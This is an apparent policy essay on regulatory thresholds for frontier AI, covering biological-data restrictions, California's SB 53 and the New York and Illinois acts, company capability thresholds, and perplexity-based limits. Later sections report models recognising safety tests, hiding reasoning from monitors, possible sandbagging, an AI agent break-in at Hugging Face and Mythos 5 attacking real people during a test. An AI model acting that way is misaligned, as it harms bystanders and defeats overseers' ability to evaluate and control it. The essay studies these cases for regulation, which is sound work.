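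The categories still need objective criteria. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise older research rules for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", because people answer such a vague question differently. But their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system certain things. They leave it to the board to set objective criteria, such as named virus families and quantities of data.

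They also assume that laboratory measurements of how viruses behave are more hazardous than sequences alone, so they place sequences only at level 1. They acknowledge that several models already use sequences to predict how well a virus will do, and that the levels would need revision if models can learn enough from them.

### Measuring and checking training data

Training compute is a single number, but data has no equivalent unit. A regulator could count records, letters or tokens, but databases overlap, and developers remove duplicates in different ways. AI-generated data complicates the count further. By early 2024, two databases together held almost a billion AI-predicted protein structures, against about 213,000 structures in the main experimental archive. Bloomfield and colleagues would also put predicted structures of level 1 viruses at level 1, but someone would have to track each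 structure's origin.

Checking a developer's claim is harder still because, as Ansari notes, compute is easier to detect than data. Running 10^23 operations would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips a month at 40 percent of peak speed, and a cloud company would have a record of the rental. The 7 billion protein sequences would fit on one ordinary hard drive, taking up less than two terabytes.

An inspector could test a finished model on viruses that its developer claimed to have excluded from the training data. A poor score would support the claim, but Evo 2's results in *ViroBench* show that a good score would not disprove it. Inspectors could more easily audit the few laboratories that produce the most sensitive data, because those laboratories would know who had received it. A regulator might therefore use a compute threshold to identify developers, and the laboratories' records to check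 which of them had hazardous data.

### The cost to research and the data already public

Universities build most of the publicly documented biological models, so a data threshold would apply to many small research groups with no compliance staff. The closest precedent is the US National Institutes of Health's screening of requests for human genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues report that its committees can take months and that researchers have little chance of appeal. The data levels would not affect most biologists, but someone developing a vaccine may need level 3 data, and secure environments with enough computing power are expensive.

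Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about the pathogen responsible for a serious outbreak, because delay could lead to deaths. This would be hard to undo, since copies of the data would remain in circulation after the outbreak ended. The exception would also apply to a pathogen newly shown to spread among people.

The same problem limits any control on data that is already public. The proposal covers only newly created data, and public databases already contain millions of viral sequences. Public biological data also keeps growing. In May 2026 Biohub, the research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a map of 6.8 billion proteins, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026). Most of these records describe harmless organisms, but they show how much data a developer can use without anyone's permission.

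New data may still be worth controlling. According to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models (2026)*, a summary of a National Academies report, good datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Measuring in detail how a virus's mutations affect its behaviour takes skilled people and expensive laboratories, so governments have a chance to restrict the data before it spreads. Restrictions would achieve less if future models could infer the same information from sequences that are already public.

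## California, New York and Illinois: compute and revenue lines that trigger safety frameworks

The federal order's separate threshold for biological models ended with the order, but state law still uses its general threshold of 10^26 operations. California's legislature was the first to use it. In August 2024 it passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) describes the bill as requiring developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. If a developer failed to take that care and such harm followed, the state could sue for damages, so the bill combined a management duty with liability for harm.

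Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he wrote that a key question was whether to regulate AI by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones, and that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards even to a large system's basic functions, because it ignored whether the system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

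Where a model is used matters a great deal for some harms, since a model can do damage screening job applicants that it could not do recommending films. It matters less for the harms in SB 1047, because somebody could get help with a weapon through an ordinary chat window. Newsom did not propose a way to measure actual risk, and he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which rules out realised harm as the trigger. Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

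The legislature had added the $100 million threshold as a second condition in response to a different complaint, that falling chip prices would bring more and more ordinary models above 10^26 operations. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, it would buy about 6 × 10^26 by 2028, so the compute needed to meet the cost condition would have risen without a new law. That would have kept the ordinary models exempt, but it would also have left a small, dangerous model even further below the threshold.

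### Four things a threshold can measure

The expert report that Newsom had requested appeared in June 2025. Bommasani and colleagues found a weakness in each of their four kinds of threshold:

| What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The developer, such as staff or revenue | Misses small laboratories with influential models, and covers big companies that only dabble in AI |
| The cost of the model, such as training compute | Predicts risk poorly and needs frequent updating |
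| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| Its impact, such as the number of users | Developers of downloadable models may not know who uses them |

They advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies with few employees, while one that is worried about misuse should look at what models can do. For catastrophic risk, this approach favours thresholds based on test results, which they called promising but not yet fully practical. They said that if lawmakers used training compute at all, it would work best as an easy first filter. They were also wary of the usual measures of company size, since Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had fairly few employees at the time.

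### The acts that followed

In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations (Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025).

SB 53 uses the same compute line as the vetoed SB 1047. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 replaces SB 1047's cost line with this revenue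 line, and drops the duty of reasonable care and the damages for breaching it.

New York and Illinois have since adopted the same compute and revenue thresholds. New York enacted the RAISE Act in 2025, then rewrote it to resemble California's law. LegiPlex (2026), a legislation tracker, dates the final version to 27 March 2026. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

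All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
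- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it responds if they could, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from using the model internally. The company must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

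The three states' laws differ mostly in supervision. The New York entries below come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois entries come mainly from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit a year later |
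| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states require developers to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also set up an office in its financial regulator, funded by the large developers, that can write further rules on reporting. From January 2027, these developers must have a current statement on file to operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement mainly covers ownership and contact details, so it is closer to a registration than a safety licence.

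OpenAI has endorsed the shared regulatory model as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The approach may spread, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Harm figures that set the subject of a plan

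The 50-casualty and $1 billion figures define which risks a developer's framework must cover, but the acts set no penalty for causing that much harm. If a model helped a terrorist kill 60 people, its developer would owe no penalty under these acts as long as it had followed its framework, told the truth about it and reported the attack on time, though it might face a lawsuit under other law. A developer that ignores its framework breaks the law even if its model never hurts anyone.

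The acts set no minimum probability for a catastrophic risk to count as "foreseeable and material". A 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in 10,000 chance could both qualify, and a company's framework can treat them alike. Each company also sets its own capability thresholds. In effect, the acts use input thresholds to determine which companies are covered, then let those companies choose the outcome measures they apply to themselves.

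This suits a regulator that cannot yet judge what is safe. It also gives developers an incentive to promise little and to be vague, because a company that commits to "appropriate" security before release is harder to penalize for breaking its framework than one that commits to a specific test. New York's wording is slightly stricter, since it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject, whereas California and Illinois require a description of how the company "approaches" it.

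### Who checks, and what a violation costs

California has no AI inspectors comparable to the meat inspectors who visited plants and still often missed weaknesses in hazard plans. Its Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries, usually every three months, of the risks from companies' internal use of their models. Otherwise, the state depends on published documents, incident reports and employees who come forward. The act protects employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents if they report a danger or a violation. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from this protection and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

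Illinois will also require an outside auditor, who must have technical expertise and no financial interest in the developer, and whose fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. This is a better arrangement than Honeywell's audits of its own chemical plant, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The audit also tests compliance with the developer's framework rather than safety, so a company can pass by following a weak one.

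The penalties are small for these companies. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation, in about 26 minutes. The same company could be fined up to $600 million under the European AI Act. If the state detected one violation in ten, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $100,000, far less than a week's delay to a major release could cost. By Coglianese and Lazer's reasoning, the fine alone would not make such a company carry out an inconvenient part of its plan. A public finding that it had broken its own safety rules might do more, because customers and courts in other cases could take the finding into account.

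The penalties also leave a gap for smaller developers. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must publish basic information about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. But California and New York penalize only large frontier developers for breaking these duties. An earlier version of the Illinois bill had the same limit, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms the penalty amounts in the enacted law. A small company could train a model above 10^26 operations and conceal an incident without facing these fines.

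### Should the trigger be the company?

Ball and Ramakrishnan would drop the compute threshold and regulate large AI developers as companies. A law might apply, for example, to any company that spends more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. They point out that American law often regulates companies this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. They estimate that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems, so the law would cover few companies.

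Part of their case is that it is hard to decide which computation to count. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and it isn't obvious whether to count the lost work, or the computation spent on an experimental method that used a great deal of it and made no difference to the model. If future models keep learning after release, training might never end. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to invent a more efficient design, then use that design to train a model that stays below it. Each question has several reasonable answers, and states whose laws have identical wording could choose different ones, so the same model could fall under the law in Illinois and outside it in New York.

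They also argue that many of the dangers come from what the company does rather than from any one model. For instance, an employee might sabotage a safety system, or a rival might steal a secret training method. The state acts partly reflect this by requiring frameworks to cover theft, internal use and internal governance. But the acts use a hybrid trigger, so the main duties apply only to a company that has both a model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $500 million in revenue.

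This combination avoids one of the problems that Bommasani and colleagues saw in tests of company size. A supermarket chain with huge revenue is not covered unless it trains a frontier model. But two conditions that must both hold will miss more developers than either would alone. The following invented companies show how a spending line of $1 billion a year would differ:

| Developer | Largest training run | Revenue | AI spending | Main state duties | Spending line |
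|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established frontier company | 5 × 10^26 | $20 billion | $15 billion | Covered | Covered |
| Large company with efficient models | 6 × 10^25 | $3 billion | $4 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Well-funded start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $50 million | $2 billion | Not covered | Covered |
| Small laboratory with a distilled model | 10^24 | $5 million | $20 million | Not covered | Not covered |

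A revenue threshold can miss a well-funded start-up. By 2025 Safe Superintelligence, a company founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion without selling a product. Because revenue reflects commercial success, spending is a better guide to how ambitious a company's research is. A revenue threshold also takes effect late, so a developer whose sales jumped from $100 million to $2 billion in a single year would not have to publish a framework until the following January.

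The last row is the main objection to any trigger based on a company's size. A small firm can have a dangerous model, as Newsom warned, and the state legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. Defenders of such triggers could reply that the largest developers usually reach a dangerous ability first, so watching them gives the government time to prepare for the rest. That time depends on how quickly others catch up. DeepSeek's R1 came out about four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model, and took about a thirtieth of the state acts' compute threshold.

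A spending threshold would lead to accounting disputes, because a company that makes phones, films and AI models can argue about which engineers do AI research. It might also cover a carmaker because of work on self-driving cars that has nothing to do with these risks. Ball's earlier objection to compute thresholds, that they reward companies for cutting an expense they already want to cut, also applies to spending thresholds, but less strongly. A company can redesign one training run more easily than it can shrink its whole research budget while competing with other developers.

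California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. Much as the expert report advised, it must consider how soon developers can tell that the law covers them, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can check it. Unlike the European Commission, the department cannot change the threshold itself, so the legislature would have to act on its recommendations.

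### California's first year

Only California's act was in force in 2026, so these laws have a short track record. The legislature had found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, and the act made such commitments enforceable. In December 2025, shortly before the act took effect, Anthropic published a framework written for it.

The first public dispute was about the wording of such a promise. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. The state can't easily penalise a company for breaking a promise that has two plausible readings.

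The number of incidents developers have reported is not yet public, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until 1 January 2027. As of early December 2026, there was no public record of a penalty under the act.

The best-known incident of the year seems to have fallen outside the act. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the break-in and that Wiener considered this a mistake. The act's definition of a "critical safety incident" includes harm on the scale of a catastrophe, and theft of a model or loss of control over one if somebody is injured or killed. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around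 the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion does not clearly fit any of these categories.

According to the California Assembly's analysis, late amendments narrowed the bill by limiting some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition and widening it later, because agencies in other fields had received so many trivial reports that they missed the important ones. Starting narrow is sensible where thousands of hospitals or airlines file reports, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an agency could read every report of a serious near miss.

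The narrow definition matters because the act's main purpose is to produce information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an assessment published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks that can improve later laws. It calls the act "a critical first step" but says that California needs more capacity to evaluate models, must ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents, and should prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research. Ziosi and her co-authors know the system well, but one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic, both of which are involved in it.

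*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Both assessments support the design of these acts as a first step, but the July break-in exposed a gap in what the state was entitled to learn.

Newsom has already moved beyond transparency. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). On 18 November his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, Governor of California, 2026). If those standards require a particular level of safety, officials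 will have to decide what to measure and what result is good enough, decisions SB 53 leaves to developers.

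## Capability thresholds: measuring what a model can do in place of the harm it might cause

Developers mostly answer both questions with capability thresholds. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and apply stronger safeguards if it could. Capability tests are the closest equivalent in AI to the Salmonella count, but they measure an earlier point on the path to harm. FSIS found bacteria on meat that people were about to eat, while a capability test shows that a model could help an attacker, whether or not one exists.

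### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work in much the same way. Each names abilities that would make a catastrophe easier to cause and links them to safeguards. The company tests for these abilities during development and before release, an internal group reviews the results, and executives decide. The three companies have set similar lower thresholds for biological weapons:

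| Company | The model crosses the threshold if it | The company must then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon | Block dangerous requests and answers, and protect the model's parameters better against theft |
| OpenAI | Gives novices meaningful help to create a known biological or chemical threat | Show before release that its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
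| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Review a safety case before release |

Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds, which cover help with creating new kinds of weapon.

Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, shows how a company uses test results to decide on safeguards. In one of Anthropic's tests, people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. Outside graders gave the internet-only group's plans an average score of 25 percent and the Opus 4 group's plans 63 percent, about 2.5 times as high. A third group, using the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, scored 42 percent.

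The groups were small, and Anthropic concluded only that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. These included software that scans conversations for weapons-related content, and limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, which make it slower to copy the model's parameters. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 the same day without these safeguards. Two months later, OpenAI made a similar precautionary decision about its ChatGPT agent.

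In both cases, executives weighed several uncertain results rather than relying on a single score. A company that writes its own threshold can also change what happens when a model crosses it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance, arguing that pausing would not make the world safer if its competitors continued. The state acts require large developers to publish and follow a framework, but they would not have prevented this change.

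### Thresholds stated as probability times harm

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and doesn't account for how many people would misuse the ability or how much damage they would do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes it from a risk threshold, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The paper observes that AI companies don't seem to use risk thresholds, although other industries do. Aviation regulators, for example, want any failure that would destroy an airliner to be less likely than one in a billion per flight hour.

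For AI misuse, the calculation might be:

extra deaths a year = attempts a year × increase in the chance of success × deaths per success

Suppose that 100 people a year try to start an epidemic, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and a success would kill 10,000 people on average. The expected number of deaths is 10 a year. A model that triples the chance of success for all of them adds 20. If safeguards keep nine in ten attackers from getting any help, it adds 2. A limit of 5 extra deaths a year would forbid releasing the model without safeguards and allow releasing it with them, while a capability test would measure the same ability in both cases.

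However, nobody knows these numbers. If the number of attempts and the chance of success could each be ten times higher or lower, the 20 extra deaths could be anything from 0.2 to 2,000, and a court could not sensibly enforce a limit of 5. Koessler and colleagues suggest using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then basing decisions mainly on capability. In the example, a limit of 5 extra deaths allows a model without safeguards to raise attackers' chance of success by half, so the regulator would need a test that can detect a 1.5-fold improvement. This approach makes the value judgement explicit, even if the estimates behind it are poor. Google DeepMind partly does this by referring to "expected harm", but it gives no number.

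### What models added in a real laboratory

The test of Opus 4 measured how well people could plan on paper. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had novices do laboratory work themselves. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, and gave each up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

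The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They had no written protocols and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff judging the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main measure was how many participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

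Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though chance could explain the gap. The AI group also got further on average and had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

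The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and the novices could not always tell. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

The trial is good evidence that AI models in mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists. But so few people completed the tasks that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers had expected about 19 percent of the internet group to finish. They estimate that, at the actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result if the model doubled the odds of success. To detect such a doubling 80 percent of the time, they would have needed roughly 650 participants. Detecting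 the 1.5-fold improvement in the earlier example would require an even larger trial.

The result is also specific to the models and users tested. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Later models may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, which were one of the main obstacles. People are also getting better at using AI, and someone with training could spot errors that a novice would miss. However, the participants had a stocked laboratory, so the trial left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials.

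Access to Opus 4 and several other models produced no clear improvement in the laboratory trial, although Opus 4 had raised scores on written plans 2.5-fold. The two trials used different tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that regulators could reach opposite conclusions about the same generation of models depending on which test the law named.

A laboratory trial measures something closer to harm, but it is too slow and expensive to run before every release. One such trial took up to 24,000 hours of participants' time. OpenAI released GPT-5 before the trial ended, and the results came out six months after the last session. A regulator might instead run a trial every year or two to learn how much practical help a given score on a cheap written test represents. Developers would give the written test to each new model, and the regulator would adjust the passing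 score after each trial.

### Models that outgrow their tests

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

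Each doubling makes the next measurement more work, because someone has to build longer tasks and time people doing them. Suppose a regulator wants 50 tasks at the limit of what models can do, with three people attempting each one. At 27 hours per attempt, that takes about 4,000 hours of skilled work. A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase in a year, so the same exercise a year later would take about 40,000 hours, which is a year of full-time work for 20 people. METR's new set already includes tasks for which it has estimated the human time.

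If the tasks are too easy, the best models all score near the maximum and the test no longer shows which is more capable. A legal threshold can still work in some of these cases, since it only has to establish that a model is above the line. But it stops working if the meaning of the score changes. If a law sets the line at 90 percent on a named test, developers might train on similar questions, or new tools might make that test easy without making models better at anything dangerous.

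Much of what a regulator would like to know is also hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its own researchers judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Weak judgement is probably reassuring in a model that might misuse its abilities, but it also means regulators can't yet rely on AI to invent harder tests.

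A law could define the capability it is concerned with, such as significant help to a novice making a biological weapon, and require an agency to choose the tests and replace them when needed. Bommasani and colleagues advised California to plan for replacing whole metrics as well as updating threshold values. The agency would need to make such changes promptly, which OSHA has not done with its list of reactive chemicals.

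### Models that suspect a test

A well-designed test can still give the wrong answer if the model treats it differently from ordinary use. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend, while a capability test measures what it can do. OpenAI has noticed the same tendency in its newer models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

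A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving any differently. Testers can check this by comparing runs with and without signs of suspicion, but a nearly always suspicious model leaves them few runs without any. If a model showed suspicion in 96 percent of 500 runs, only 20 would remain for comparison. If it misbehaved in 2 percent of such runs, the testers would have a 67 percent chance of seeing no misbehaviour in those 20, and might wrongly conclude that it behaves well when it thinks nobody is testing it.

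Testers usually learn that a model suspects it is being tested from the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their written reasoning when told to. A model could therefore suspect a test without leaving any written sign.

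The main danger for a capability threshold is that a model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognise an emissions test, but a language model might work out for itself that a high score on a weapons test would lead to restrictions. AISI's 96 percent figure comes from tests of behaviour and does not show that any model has sandbagged, but it suggests that the first step, recognising the test, would not be hard.

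A legal test should treat high and low scores differently. A working solution shows that the model has the ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. A low score might mean that the model lacks the ability, that it held back, or that the testers prompted it badly. Before accepting a low score, a regulator could require the developer to try to bring out hidden ability, for instance by training a copy of the model on similar questions, which usually makes it harder for the model to fail on purpose.

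A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. In July 2026, during one of AISI's own tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seemed to think the test was a simulation. A law should do the same, or developers could dismiss any bad result by saying that the model knew it was in a test.

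### Perplexity as a common yardstick

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen and does not depend on questions or tasks. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. The average loss over a long text, where lower is better, is the log-perplexity, which is another name for the loss in DeepMind's scaling formula.

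OpenAI measured its own models on a fixed set of its internal code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main results. The last column converts them, assuming natural logarithms, into the typical probability that a model gave to the right token:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
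| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The milestone might be a replacement for the current practice of reading models' written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman developed the idea a week later, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human ability.

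A perplexity limit would restrict general ability, whereas each threshold in the company frameworks is tied to a specific danger. The theory is that new dangers tend to appear as general ability grows, and that nobody may be testing for them yet.

Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute because it falls when a developer finds a way to get a better model from the same number of operations. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and less than six months at the new one.

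Comparing companies is harder, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their average losses per token are 0.77 and 0.59, so the second model looks much better. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would largely solve this, provided both models are tested on the same passage.

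Nobody knows which abilities will appear at which level. Pachocki gives a range in which he expects transformative abilities, but he does not know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would therefore rest on a guess about danger, much like a limit at 10^26 operations.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) and published Anthropic's own figures in return. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three problems with basing a limit on it.

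The first is that it measures a model after pre-training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems. ifeng Tech's *Anthropic Responds to the Idea of an AI Speed Limit* (2026), a Chinese report on his post, gives his comparison of four OpenAI models, which uses a general capability score from Anthropic:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
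| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. For most of that time, OpenAI's progress came mainly from the stage of training that perplexity doesn't measure.

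The second problem is that a developer can easily make the perplexity figure worse on purpose without making the model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that never produces the letter Z. It gives any token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite, though it could still be extremely capable. A less obvious method would be to mix 10 percent random guesses into the predictions. This multiplies the probability of the right token by roughly 0.9 and adds about 0.1 to the log-perplexity, so a model at 0.69 would score about 0.79. An auditor who could read the code would find this quickly. It would be harder to tell whether an unusual choice of training data or training objective was meant to worsen the figure or to build a better model.

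Third, a limit on pre-training would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that pursue the wrong goals. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated settings, and there is evidence that faulty settings contributed to some recent incidents. This concern resembles Ball's objection to compute thresholds, since in both cases developers would have a reason to shift their work to whatever the law does not measure.

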